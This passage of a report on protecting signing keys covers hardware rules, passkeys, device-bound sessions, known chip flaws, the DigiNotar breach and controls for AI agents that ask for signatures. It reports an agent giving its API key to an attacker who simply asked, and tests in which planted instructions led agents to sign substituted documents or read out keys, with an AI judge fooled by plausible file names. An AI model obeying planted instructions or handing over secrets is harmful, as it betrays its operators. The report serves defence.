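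Cloud services are probably the best choice for most companies of Larkfield's size, since they are cheap and keep good records. But a buyer has to distinguish between a key service, which signs without releasing the key, and a secrets store, which releases the key to any program with permission. The intruder that Sysdig watched in May 2026 got an SSH key from a secrets store by requesting it. Even with a key service, an intruder who becomes an administrator of the cloud account can grant itself permission to sign.

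### The rules for code-signing keys

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), which CAs and software makers agree between them, require a publisher that wants a code-signing certificate from a public CA to generate and keep its key in a hardware module certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or Common Criteria EAL4+. This rule has applied since 1 June 2023. Before that, an ordinary publisher could use an uncertified USB token if it promised to keep the token apart from the signing computer between sessions.

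The publisher can own the module, use one in the cloud, or hire a signing service that keeps keys for its customers. Cloud users have to log every access to the key and every change to its configuration. Signing services need a module at Level 3 or EAL4+, and must require either multi-factor authentication or authentication between servers before they sign.

The CA has to verify that the publisher is really using such a module, and it can choose between several methods:

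- It can check an attestation from the device.
- It can send the publisher a device with the key already inside.
- It can accept a report from an approved auditor who watched the publisher create the key.
- It can accept a report on how the publisher has configured its cloud service.
- It can accept an audit, which the publisher's own staff may carry out, stating that the publisher uses only suitable hardware.

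CAs also accept a few other kinds of evidence, such as a contract with a signing service, and the kinds vary a lot in strength. An attestation ties a particular key to one device, whereas an internal audit describes what the publisher normally does, so the publisher is more or less vouching for itself. Publishers that want to be sure should get an attestation even if their CA would accept weaker evidence.

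CAs have stricter rules for their own keys. Their modules need FIPS Level 3 or the Common Criteria equivalent, and no one can create a key alone. To create a root key, the CA must follow a written script while an auditor watches or a camera records, and the auditor then reports whether the CA kept to it.

These rules would have made it much harder to copy keys like the two that Stuxnet's makers used, though not to get malware signed on the publisher's own systems. They also don't protect against an attacker who can compute the private key from the certificate. The June 2026 version sets key sizes for RSA, DSA and the curves P-256, P-384 and P-521, but none for ML-DSA. A publisher worried about P-256 can move to P-384 or to RSA with at least 3,072 bits, but it can't get a public certificate for an ML-DSA key until the rules change.

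These rules don't cover internal CAs, and public CAs don't require hardware for website keys. Larkfield would have to decide for itself to put its login-token key and its office CA keys in hardware, although both rank above its code-signing key.

### Passkeys

Passkeys use the same idea for ordinary logins. A passkey is a key pair that a phone, computer or security key creates for one account on one website, and it replaces the password. It doesn't need a certificate, because the website stores the public key.

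1. When the user registers, the website sends a random challenge, and the user's device creates a key pair for that website's name.
2. The browser sends back the public key, and the website stores it with the account.
3. The next time the user logs in, the website sends a new challenge.
4. The user unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. The device signs the challenge together with the website's name, which comes from the browser and not from the user.
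6. The website checks the signature with the stored public key.

A fake website can't trick the user into giving it a useful signature, because the browser reports the fake site's name and the device has no key for it.

Many passkeys are not strictly hardware-bound. Apple, Google and several password managers copy them between a person's devices so that losing a phone doesn't lock them out. This is reasonable for most people, but a thief who takes over the account used to sync the passkeys may get them too. Administrators should use passkeys that stay on a security key.

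### Device-bound web sessions

After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request to show that the user has logged in. Malware that copies the cookie can continue the session elsewhere without the passkey. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Google's account of its solution, that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system.

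Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) make a stolen cookie expire quickly and tie its renewal to a key in the user's device. Delitz (2025), in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*, describes the process:

1. After the user logs in, the server sends a normal cookie and a header that invites the browser to register a key.
2. The browser has the computer's security chip create a key pair for this session. It sends the public key to the server in a message signed with the private key.
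3. The server stores the public key and issues a short-lived cookie. The cookie lasts 300 seconds in the example that Helme gives in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless*.
4. The browser sends this cookie with its requests as usual, without any further signatures.
5. When the cookie is about to expire, or has expired, the browser contacts the server's refresh address. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server issues a new cookie.

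A thief who copies a cookie that lasts five minutes can use it for two and a half minutes on average, if the theft happens at a random moment. That would be too short for most people who buy stolen cookies, but an AI agent could do a lot in that time, including adding its own login method to the account. Websites should therefore ask for the passkey again before allowing such a change.

Google made DBSC available to all Chrome users on Windows in April 2026. In May it turned DBSC on by default for its business customers, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Microsoft (2026) lists DBSC among the features of Edge 147. The table shows the status in early October, when Delitz last checked.

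| Browser | Passkeys | Device-bound sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | Yes | On Windows with a TPM, and gradually on macOS with Apple's Secure Enclave |
| Edge | Yes | Since version 147, probably on the same systems as Chrome |
| Safari | Yes | Under discussion, with nothing announced |
| Firefox | Yes | No, and Mozilla's position on the idea is negative |

Each website also has to add support for DBSC. In browsers without DBSC, the session continues with an ordinary cookie, as Helme explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*. This makes DBSC easy to introduce, but the protection can be missing without anyone noticing. Helme's own Mac was in a control group for which Google had switched off the feature that creates the keys, and Chrome gave no warning. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults that turned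 protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to be working.

The server also receives no attestation, because Google did not want websites to use one to track people. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), acknowledges that malware already on the computer when the session starts can therefore register its own key, which need not be in a chip. Google reports a "significant reduction in session theft" since it began using the protocol but gives no figures, so it is hard to know how well DBSC works in practice.

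### Four failures, and who could exploit them

Researchers have broken several kinds of hardware used to protect keys. For a defender worried about AI systems, the most important difference between the attacks is whether someone has to handle the device. A remote AI system could attempt a software-only attack, but would need a person's help with the others.

| Flaw | Access needed | Equipment | Time | Software alone? |
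| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROCA (2017) | The public key | Rented computers, at up to about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key | Up to 17 days on 1,000 machines | Yes |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | An account on the computer, or a connection to its VPN | An ordinary computer | Minutes locally, about five hours over a network | Yes |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | The opened device, for a few minutes | About €10,000 | About a day of computing afterwards | No |
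| TEE.fail (2025) | The server's memory slots and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | One signing operation, once everything is in place | No |

#### ROCA

Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, supplied a software library that generated RSA keys inside smart cards, TPMs and security tokens. Nemec and colleagues (2017) found in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that the library chose primes using a shortcut formula based on powers of 65,537, which could produce only a small fraction of the possible primes. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

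The formula also left a pattern that anyone can check for. Powers of 65,537 leave a remainder of either 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and so do every affected prime and the product of any two of them. A sound RSA modulus can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, so it has a one in five chance of looking affected. Repeating the test with dozens of other small primes takes microseconds, and practically no sound key matches the pattern for all of them.

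Computing an affected private key took much longer but was still affordable. CRoCS's *Public disclosure* (2017), from the university laboratory that led the research, estimates that a 2,048-bit key would take about 141 years on one processor core, or $20,000 to $40,000. Published methods are still far from breaking sound keys of that size. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) gives a worst case of 17 days on 1,000 cloud machines for a 2,048-bit key, and 45 minutes and $76 for a 1,024-bit key. The average attack would take half the time and money.

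An affected key could have passed every step of the procedure above. The chip had created the key, would not export it, and could truthfully attest to both, but anyone with the certificate could work out the private key. The researchers announced the flaw two weeks before they presented the details. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) uses this as a case study in how quickly others can develop an attack from a partial disclosure. Owners should assume that attackers will need even less time now that AI models can do research-level mathematics.

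#### TPM-Fail

In the other three attacks, the attacker looks for the secret random number that goes into each elliptic-curve signature. A small example shows why this number is enough to find the private key. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The private key is d = 9, the hash of the message is h = 5, and the secret number is k = 3. The signature has two parts, r and s. A real signer computes r from k, but this example uses r = 2. The signer then chooses s so that k × s and h + r × d leave the same remainder. Here h + r × d = 5 + 2 × 9 = 23, which leaves 1, so s = 4 works because k × s = 3 × 4 = 12 also leaves 1.

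Anyone who has the message and the signature knows h, r and s. If they also learn that k is 3, they know that 5 + 2 × d must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and the only value of d from 0 to 10 that fits is 9.

*TPM-FAIL* showed that some TPMs revealed part of k through the time they took to sign. It reports that about 1,300 signatures were enough to recover a 256-bit key from Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware and not on a separate chip. So few are enough because an attacker can combine fragments of k from different signatures. Suppose signing is noticeably quicker when k starts with four zero bits, which happens in one signature out of 16. The attacker then gets about 81 useful signatures from 1,300, and each reveals four bits. Together they give 81 × 4 = 324 bits of information, more than the 256 in the key. Lattice reduction, the technique behind the HAWK attack, can recover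 the whole key from these fragments.

The Intel attack took less than two minutes in the best case. The Register reports 4 to 20 minutes, depending on the attacker's level of access. Fewer than 40,000 signatures were enough to recover the key from a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics and certified to Common Criteria EAL4+.

The researchers also obtained the key of a VPN server (which lets people into a private network) over a network connection by timing 45,000 handshakes, which took about five hours. The attack worked only because the server used its TPM to authenticate itself and the attacker was a client who was allowed to connect. An AI agent with one stolen VPN login would meet the second condition, but a single user who connects 45,000 times in five hours is easy to spot and block. Both manufacturers have since fixed the flaw, though TPMs that haven't been updated are still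 vulnerable.

#### EUCLEAK

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found another timing flaw in Infineon's chips, this time by measuring the faint electromagnetic signals they give off while signing. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, which belongs to the most widely used family of security keys. The attacker has to open the case, hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes, and then run a computation for about 24 hours, which Roche thinks further work could cut to less than an hour. If the account also has a password, the attacker needs that too.

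The flaw had been in Infineon's products for 14 years and went undetected in about 80 certification evaluations, some at the highest levels. This is a strong argument against treating certification as proof of security. Roche's work took two years, but a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks, as Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*.

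YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are safe from the attack. Owners can't update the firmware on older ones, so anyone guarding a very valuable account should replace them. NinjaLab, Roche's company, says that for everyone else, using an affected key is still safer than using none.

#### TEE.fail

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of an ordinary processor that encrypts its memory so even the machine's administrator can't read it. Some companies keep keys in one as a cheaper or faster alternative to an HSM. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put a home-made device between a server's memory and its processor to observe the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

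If the processor writes the same data to the same place in memory twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. The researchers exploited this weakness by building a list of encrypted values they could recognise, then watching the server make a signature and reading off k piece by piece. They also had to modify the operating system to steer the right data through the part of memory they were watching.

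One of the keys they obtained this way was an Intel attestation key. They could use it to sign false statements that software was running in a protected environment, and these passed as genuine. A CA that relied on such a statement would have issued a certificate for a key that anyone could copy. TPMs and HSMs use separate attestation keys, which were not affected.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company does not plan a fix either, because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Owners who keep keys in a TEE therefore have to trust whoever runs the building where the hardware is kept.

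#### What AI systems could add

EUCLEAK and TEE.fail require physical access, so an AI agent acting on its own could not carry them out, though a criminal group with an AI system could send someone to do the physical part. AI is more likely to change how often people find flaws like ROCA and TPM-Fail. Researchers found ROCA by studying large numbers of RSA keys exported from smart cards, and an AI model could study keys in the same way. TPM-Fail needed only a clock and many signatures. Researchers found both flaws even though chip makers keep much of their code secret.

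The list of software-only attacks may therefore be incomplete. An owner who records which chip made each key can find the keys affected by a newly announced flaw in minutes instead of weeks.

### What hardware does not stop

An intruder who controls the computer can usually get the device to sign for them. W3C says this of web sessions, where any program running as the user can probably still use the key. Slow hardware adds little protection, because a TPM that makes ten signatures a second could make 864,000 in a day, and an intruder who can use a CA's key needs only one signature to create their own CA certificate.

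Keeping the key in hardware still stops an intruder from copying it. If the signing key that agents stole from OpenAI had been in an HSM, they could not have left a copy for other agents, which would have had to break into the server again to use the key. Once the owner has removed an intruder from every system that can reach the key, the intruder can't make new signatures, though those already made may remain valid. Controlling which requests the HSM accepts is a separate problem.

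### What an auditor would check

An auditor should start with the highest-ranked keys and ask for evidence about each one, because a policy stating that all keys are in HSMs does very little to show that they are.

1. Ask for the attestation and verify it up to the manufacturer's root. The public key in it has to match the certificate that the system is using today.
2. Check whether the device generated the key or imported it. If it was an import, find out where the original was and who could read it, and recommend a replacement.
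3. Identify the actual device. Look at the configuration of the signing program to see whether it points to hardware or to an emulator such as SoftHSM.
4. Create a test key with the same settings and try to export it. The device should refuse, including when an administrator asks.
5. Compare each model and firmware version with published flaws, and run the ROCA test on every RSA public key in the inventory. The test needs no access to the devices.
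6. Read the device's security certificate. It often covers only certain firmware versions and one mode of operation, and the owner may be using another.
7. Find the backups of each key. Only another HSM should be able to decrypt them, and the auditor should see who can authorise that.
8. For code-signing keys, ask which method the CA used to verify the hardware. If it relied on an internal audit, get an attestation as well.
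9. Count the security keys and smart cards, and check that each is with the person who is supposed to have it. A missing one matters more since EUCLEAK.
10. For websites that use DBSC, copy the cookies from a test session to a second computer and wait until the short-lived cookie has expired. If the second computer is still logged in, the session is not bound to the device.

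## Controlling who can make a key sign

An intruder who can't copy a key may still be able to use it. This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch CA whose certificates were accepted by browsers around the world. DigiNotar kept its CA keys in HSMs, in a room that staff entered through an airlock, using a hand scan and a PIN. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security company Fox-IT's report on the break-in, identified 531 false certificates that an intruder had issued using those keys.

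### How DigiNotar's approvals failed

An ordinary request at DigiNotar went through four steps.

1. A customer asked for a certificate on the company's website.
2. Two employees approved the request, and DigiNotar's software marked it as approved in a database.
3. An employee in a separate room sent the request to one of eight CA servers.
4. The CA server had the HSM sign the certificate automatically.

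Because the CA servers signed automatically, an intruder who controlled one of them did not need the two employees. As a further safeguard, a key in the HSM worked only after an authorised employee had inserted a smartcard and typed a PIN. But several of the servers were signing routine lists of revoked certificates with nobody present, so staff must have left those keys active. DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had inserted or removed a card. The investigators could rule out misuse for only one CA, which served card payments in shops, because its smartcard had reportedly been in a vault the whole time.

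The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June through outdated software, reached the CA servers on 1 July, and obtained the first false certificate on 10 July. All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a domain administrator could control them all, and at least one administrator had a weak password.

DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test wasn't working at the time. When staff repaired it on 19 July, it immediately showed a mismatch. They revoked the false certificates they could find but missed one for Google's sites, which somebody then used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The company learned of this only after a Gmail user posted a browser warning on 28 August, and it was bankrupt by 20 September.

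The true number of false certificates may be higher than 531. The CA servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder could edit them, and the HSM lost its logs whenever someone switched it off.

### A separate signing service

A signing service is a program on its own machine that handles signature requests from people, servers and AI agents. The HSM accepts requests only from this service. A caller has to log in to the service and send it the whole document. The service checks the request, computes the hash itself, and passes the hash to the HSM.

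Sending the whole document matters because a hash doesn't reveal what it was made from. An HSM that receives a hash can't distinguish a software update from malware, and neither can a signing service that lets callers send only hashes.

A signing service has to be harder to break into than the machines that call it. DigiNotar's CA servers were already a kind of signing service, but that did not protect the company. The service needs its own administrator accounts, outside the company's main domain, and the people who run it should not also approve requests. Its logs should go to another machine. Hoogstraaten and colleagues suggest putting that machine behind a gateway that carries data in only one direction, so that an intruder on the signing service could not edit the logs.

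### Rules on what may be signed

Once the service has the whole document, it can refuse anything outside a narrow list. Public CAs have detailed rules of this kind. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* forbid a website's certificate from allowing its owner to act as a CA or sign code. They also require the CA to have confirmed that the applicant controls every name in the certificate, and the start date to fall within 48 hours of signing. A program can check all of these except the applicant's control of the names, which requires outside evidence.

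Investigators at DigiNotar could not rule out that the intruder had made backdated certificates that looked the same as genuine ones, so nobody could rely on the genuine ones either. A separate service that refused old dates would have removed that doubt, at least for certificates from before the break-in.

Requiring an approved request in the database for every certificate probably wouldn't have stopped the intruder, who had also taken over the database server. Approvals have to be something an intruder can't forge by editing the database. For example, each approver could sign the approval with a key on a personal smartcard, and the signing service could check those signatures.

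Limits written into a certificate also depend on the relying party to enforce them. Someone calling themselves "ComodoHacker" signed a small program with the key for the false Google certificate. The certificate did not mention code signing, but Windows accepted the signature.

Larkfield could restrict its code-signing key to requests that come from its build server, are for its own program, and have a higher version number than the last release. It could sign login tokens only for existing accounts and with a lifetime of at most an hour. An intruder who controls the build server could still submit a malicious program with the right name and version number, and no simple rule would block it.

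### Rate limits

A limit on the number of signatures works best for keys that sign rarely. Larkfield's code-signing key makes about three signatures a week, so the service can refuse the fourth and alert someone.

The login-token key is harder to limit because it needs about 22 signatures a second on a busy morning. With a limit of 30 a second, an intruder could get a token for each of the 40,300 accounts in about 22 minutes. Larkfield could set a much lower limit at night, say ten a minute, which would stretch this to 67 hours. An intruder who waited for the morning would use up signatures that real users need, so some users would fail to log in and complain.

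Rate limits do little against an intruder who needs only one signature. A single certificate was enough for the attack on Google's users in Iran. An intruder could also use up the week's three signatures, which would stop Larkfield from releasing an urgent fix. I would still set limits, mainly because a caller that reaches its limit is a clear sign that something is wrong.

### A person's approval, tied to the content

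Many security keys can require a touch before each signature. This stops a remote intruder from signing when nobody is at the device, but a touch shows only that someone was present. In the toy RSA example, suppose an administrator touches the device to sign the message 4, but malware on the administrator's computer has replaced the request with a 5. The device's light blinks the same way for both messages, so the administrator sees no sign of the change, and the device returns 14, a valid signature for 5.

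Approval is much stronger when it covers one exact document.

1. The caller sends the document to the signing service, which computes its hash.
2. The approver gets the document on a different computer and computes the hash there.
3. After checking the document, the approver signs a short statement containing the hash, the name of the key to be used, and an expiry time.
4. The service checks the approver's signature and compares the two hashes. If they match, it marks the approval as used and has the HSM sign.

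If an intruder changes even one character of the document after step 3, its hash changes and the service refuses to sign it. The weak point is now the approver's check. Nobody can check a finished 50-megabyte program by reading it, so the approver needs another method, such as comparing it with a build made on a separate machine from the same reviewed source code. If the two builds have the same hash, an intruder could have altered the program only by tampering with both machines or with the source.

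### Offline roots and key ceremonies

A root CA may use its key to sign only once or twice a year, so the key doesn't need a network connection. The owner can keep it in an HSM in a safe and take it out for a key ceremony, a scripted meeting at which several people use the key together. DigiNotar's root CA server was on the same network as its other CA servers. The intruder took it over too, and investigators found seven serial numbers on it that matched no known certificate.

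The smartcards that activate the HSM go to different people. If any three of five cards can activate it, two dishonest or careless holders aren't enough to let someone misuse the key, and the owner can still use the key after losing two cards. The CA/Browser Forum (2026) lists this "n out of m" control among its requirements for CA private keys.

A ceremony to certify a new issuing CA might go like this:

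1. Two people open the safe and check the seals on the HSM and on a laptop that has never been online.
2. Someone brings in the request for the new certificate on a USB stick. Those present compare its hash with a printed copy from the team that made the request.
3. Three cardholders insert their cards and type their PINs.
4. Before signing, they read out the name, dates and limits in the new certificate.
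5. The HSM signs, and a witness records the new certificate's hash.
6. The holders take back their cards, and everything else returns to the safe.

Public CAs must follow a script when they create root keys, while an auditor watches or a camera records. The Forum's text on *CA Key Pair Generation* applies the same rule to an issuing CA's key when an unrelated company will run that CA. The auditor's report must also cover the controls that kept the new key intact and confidential. These rules don't apply to Larkfield's office root, but following them would take little more than an afternoon a year.

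The request on the USB stick comes from a networked computer, so an intruder can still try to get a bad certificate into the ceremony. The read-through in step 4 is meant to catch this, but it works only if the people in the room understand what they are reading.

### When the caller is an AI agent

An AI agent is an unusual caller because anyone who can put text in front of it may be able to change what it asks for. METR (2026) describes a March 2026 attack on agents that one of its researchers was running on a personal cloud server. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but a fault in the control app, which was written largely by AI, silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server and openly asked an agent for its API key, a secret that lets whoever has it use a company's AI models, and the agent provided it.

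Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR suspects the attacker found the server by looking through lists of newly registered sites, possibly the same certificate logs that defenders use for their inventories.

The stolen secret was not a certificate's private key, and METR believes the attacker got no sensitive information. But an agent can give away private keys in much the same way, as the OpenClaw case showed.

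The METR case also supports setting limits. METR had no way to cap spending on this key, and its staff were used to seeing heavy usage and meaningless error messages. The attacker spent about $28,600 a day on average. A cap of $5,000 a day would have held the total to $105,000 and might have drawn attention on the first day. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

### Approving a hash before the agent starts

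Sambrook and Sovio designed their hardware keystore for agents on the assumption that someone will eventually trick the agent. Their main idea is to fix what may be signed before the agent reads anything that could mislead it.

1. The person in charge computes the hash of the approved document and registers it with a control program that stands between the agent and the hardware. The agent has no tool for registering or changing a hash.
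2. The agent starts work, reads whatever it needs to, and asks for a signature.
3. The control program checks that the agent has permission for this type of request and has not used up its quota, which was 15 signatures per session in the tests.
4. It compares the document's hash with the registered one and refuses within a millisecond if they differ.
5. If nobody registered a hash, or the agent has read a web page during the session, the program asks a person. No answer counts as a refusal.

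Before it asks anyone, the program also uses a second AI model to check whether the request fits the user's original instruction. This model receives details such as the file's name and size but not its contents.

Registering a hash works when a developer has reviewed a software patch and only wants the agent to apply it. If the agent is supposed to find a bug and write the patch itself, there is no patch to hash yet, so the signing request goes to a person.

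Sambrook and Sovio tested the design with open-weight models that tend to follow planted instructions. The instructions were in documents and emails for the first three rows of the table, and in the descriptions of the agent's tools for the other rows.

| Attack | Trials with and without the controls | Success without | Success with | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign a different document | 72 each | 22% | 0% | The registered hash |
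| Sign something else before the main task | 36 each | 6% | 0% | The registered hash |
| Read out the private key | 36 each | 22% | 0% | There was no key file |
| Sign a different document, with no hash registered | 60 each | 93% | 0% | Nobody approved it |
| The same, with only the AI judge on | 60 each | 90% | 0% | The AI judge |
| The same, but the file has a plausible name | 60 each | 75% | 73% | Nothing |

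Across the first three rows, attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 trials (18.1%) without the controls and in none with them. The controls blocked none of the 10 legitimate tasks the models attempted.

The result for the registered hash is convincing because a different document has a different hash, however clever the attack is. The AI judge is much less reliable. It blocked every attempt to substitute a file with an unrelated name, but it blocked none of the 60 attempts in which the file's name looked like a later version of the expected contract. Sambrook and Sovio report this as a central finding, and their guarantees don't rely on the judge.

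The zero in the fourth row needs more caution because no person took part in those trials. The attacks failed because their approval requests timed out, and in the tests of legitimate work the software approved requests automatically. The trials show that suspicious requests reach the approval step, but not that a busy person would refuse them.

The design also assumes that the agent can't take over the operating system. This is a big assumption after the intrusion at Hugging Face, so the control program should run on a separate machine that the agent can't administer. The agent also must not have another route to the same key. Ordinary developer tools can send requests straight to the hardware, so an agent that can run them could bypass every check. Sambrook and Sovio therefore recommend separate keys for people and agents. Their prototype's log has no protection against tampering, and DigiNotar's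 experience suggests that this protection should be one of the first additions.

### Splitting a key into shares

All of these controls leave one complete key in one device. Another approach is to divide the key among several holders so that none can sign alone. This is usually done with Shamir's secret sharing, which encodes the key in the equation of a line.

The calculations below keep only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is 5. The owner picks a random slope, 3, which gives the line 5 + 3x, and hands out points on it. Holder 1 gets 5 + 3 = 8, holder 2 gets 5 + 6 = 11, and holder 3 gets 5 + 9 = 14. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which nobody receives.

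Any two holders can find the line and follow it back to zero:

- Holders 1 and 2 see a rise of 3 in one step, so the secret is 8 − 3 = 5.
- Holders 2 and 3 also see a rise of 3 in one step, so the secret is 11 − 2 × 3 = 5.
- Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 in two steps, or 3 per step, so the secret is 8 − 3 = 5.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. A thief who has only the share 8 can draw a line from it to every possible secret from 0 to 16, and all 17 are equally likely. To require three holders instead of two, the owner uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

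#### Refreshing the shares

A patient intruder might steal one share this year and another next year. The holders can prevent this by adding a line that passes through zero, such as 4x, which changes their shares but not the secret. Holder 1's share becomes 8 + 4 = 12. Holder 2's becomes 11 + 8 = 19, which leaves 2 when divided by 17, and holder 3's becomes 14 + 12 = 26, which leaves 9.

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 7x, so any two of them still give the secret, 5. For example, holder 1's new share is 12 and holder 2's is 2. That drop of 10 is equivalent to a rise of 7, because only remainders after division by 17 count, and 12 − 7 = 5. If a thief combines holder 1's old share, 8, with holder 2's new share, 2, the drop of 6 is equivalent to a rise of 11. Since 8 − 11 = −3, which is equivalent to 14, the thief gets the wrong secret and learns nothing about the right one.

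In a real system, no one person should choose the 4. Each holder picks a random line through zero and sends each of the others their point on it. Everyone then adds up what they receive. The holders must then delete their old shares, including any in backups. Refreshing doesn't help if a thief already has two shares from the same period, because the secret and the public key stay the same.

### Signing without putting the key together

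Shamir's method is well suited to backups of a root key. It is less suitable for everyday signing, because someone has to combine the shares on one computer, where an intruder can copy the whole key. A threshold signature avoids combining the shares. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used method called FROST in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol*, published as RFC 9591. In FROST, the holders keep Shamir shares of the key, and a coordinator passes messages between them.

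In the first round, each participating holder picks two secret random numbers for this signature only. The holder computes a public value, called a commitment, from each number and sends both commitments to the coordinator.

In the second round, the coordinator sends every holder the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder checks that its own commitments are on the list, computes a piece of the signature from its share and its random numbers, and sends the piece back. The holder then deletes the random numbers. The coordinator adds the pieces to get the signature.

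The original shares, 8 and 11, show why this works. Holders 1 and 2 could recover the secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, which multiplies holder 1's share by 2 and holder 2's by −1. Suppose the message, the commitments and the public key together hash to 3. To keep the arithmetic short, let each holder have one random number instead of two, 4 for holder 1 and 6 for holder 2.

- Holder 1 sends 4 + 2 × 8 × 3 = 52, which leaves 1.
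- Holder 2 sends 6 − 11 × 3 = −27, which leaves 7.
- The coordinator adds 1 and 7 to get 8.

Someone with the whole key, 5, and the random number 4 + 6 = 10 would have computed 10 + 5 × 3 = 25, which also leaves a remainder of 8. The holders produce the same signature without anyone computing the whole key. The coordinator can't work out the shares from the 1 and the 7 without knowing the random numbers, which is why a holder must never use the same random number twice.

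The key can still be exposed when it is created. If one person creates it and hands out the shares, that person's computer has held the whole key. The holders can avoid this by generating the shares jointly, but Connolly and colleagues leave the method out of their specification.

FROST also doesn't check whether a message should be signed. If both holders sign whatever the coordinator sends, an intruder who controls the coordinator can get anything signed without stealing a share. Each holder therefore needs to check the content itself, against its own copy of the rules.

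One holder can stall a signature by sending a bad piece or none. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad piece and try again with another holder, if enough remain.

The choice of algorithm is currently a more serious drawback. FROST works with elliptic curves, and the version most compatible with existing software produces Ed25519 signatures. Splitting a key doesn't protect against an attacker who can compute it from the public key, so the unconfirmed reports about 256-bit curves are a reason not to build a new system on that version now. Larkfield controls the services that check its login tokens, so it could get much the same protection by requiring two ordinary ML-DSA signatures from separate machines. Each token would be larger, but Larkfield wouldn't need a special protocol.

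### Whether the holders really are independent

Connolly and colleagues assume that an attacker controls fewer holders than the threshold. How safe that assumption is depends on what the holders have in common.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that two named holders are both compromised that year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both run the same software and one flaw in it accounts for all of the risk, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single holder.

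Most real cases lie between full independence and full dependence, usually closer to dependence than people expect. If half of each holder's 10% chance of being compromised comes from a shared flaw, the chance that both are compromised is about 5.3%, nearly all of it from that flaw. When any two of three holders can sign, the attacker has three pairs to choose from, so the chance of compromising enough holders is 2.8% even if they are fully independent, rather than the 1% for a single pair.

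DigiNotar's eight CA servers illustrate shared risk. They had the same administrators, and the intruder took over all eight. Capable AI attackers increase this risk because an agent that finds an unknown flaw in one holder's software can use it within minutes on other holders that run the same software. Two AI agents that run on the same model are also poor checks on each other, because an instruction that misleads one will often mislead the other.

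Holders should therefore have different administrators, operating systems, device makers and networks. For the most valuable keys, at least one holder should be a person with an offline device.

### What approval costs

People get worse at checking requests as the number of requests grows. Even if a reviewer keeps catching 95% of bad requests, an agent that submits 20, each worded differently, has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the service suspends the caller after the first refusal, the chance falls to 5%. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype doesn't limit how many requests reach the reviewer, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

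The best remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Registered hashes help because a person approves a document once, at a calm moment, and isn't interrupted later. Reviewers should also receive a readable summary of what has changed since the last approval, produced by something other than the agent requesting the signature.

Delay is the other drawback. In the same prototype, a request with a registered hash took about 10 milliseconds with a software keystore and 350 milliseconds with a real TPM, and the AI judge added about a second. The system slowed down badly under load. With 20 agents signing at once, requests that went through the judge took 24 seconds on average. On the TPM, with the judge off, 67 of 100 requests failed, nearly all because the agents' five-minute sessions or quotas ran out first.

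Delays are longer when people must approve each signature, and an approval threshold can shorten or lengthen them. If each of three approvers is reachable 90% of the time, a rule that requires all three can be met only 73% of the time, while a rule that requires any two can be met 97% of the time.

Larkfield could set its controls as follows.

| Key | Who may ask | What the service will sign | Human approval |
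| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login-token | The login server | Tokens for existing accounts, lasting up to an hour | None, since there are far too many requests |
| Code-signing | The build server | Larkfield's own program, with a new version number | Any two of three people, for the exact hash |
| Office issuing CA | The server that enrols new machines | Certificates for machines on the staff list | One person, for administrators' machines only |
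| Office root CA | Nobody over the network | Certificates for issuing CAs | Three of five cardholders, at a ceremony |

If each code-signing review takes 15 minutes, three releases a week take an hour and a half of staff time. Larkfield also has to decide how to sign an urgent fix at two in the morning. An emergency password that skips the approvals would be the first thing an intruder looked for, so Larkfield would do better to pay a second approver to be on call.

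## Shortening lifetimes and replacing keys on schedule

Approvals and rate limits don't restrict how an intruder uses a key they have already copied. The intruder can sign with it for as long as relying parties accept it. This period is the key's exposure window. The owner may never learn of the theft, so it helps if the window ends automatically. That requires short-lived certificates and a new key for each one.

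### Renewing a certificate doesn't replace the key

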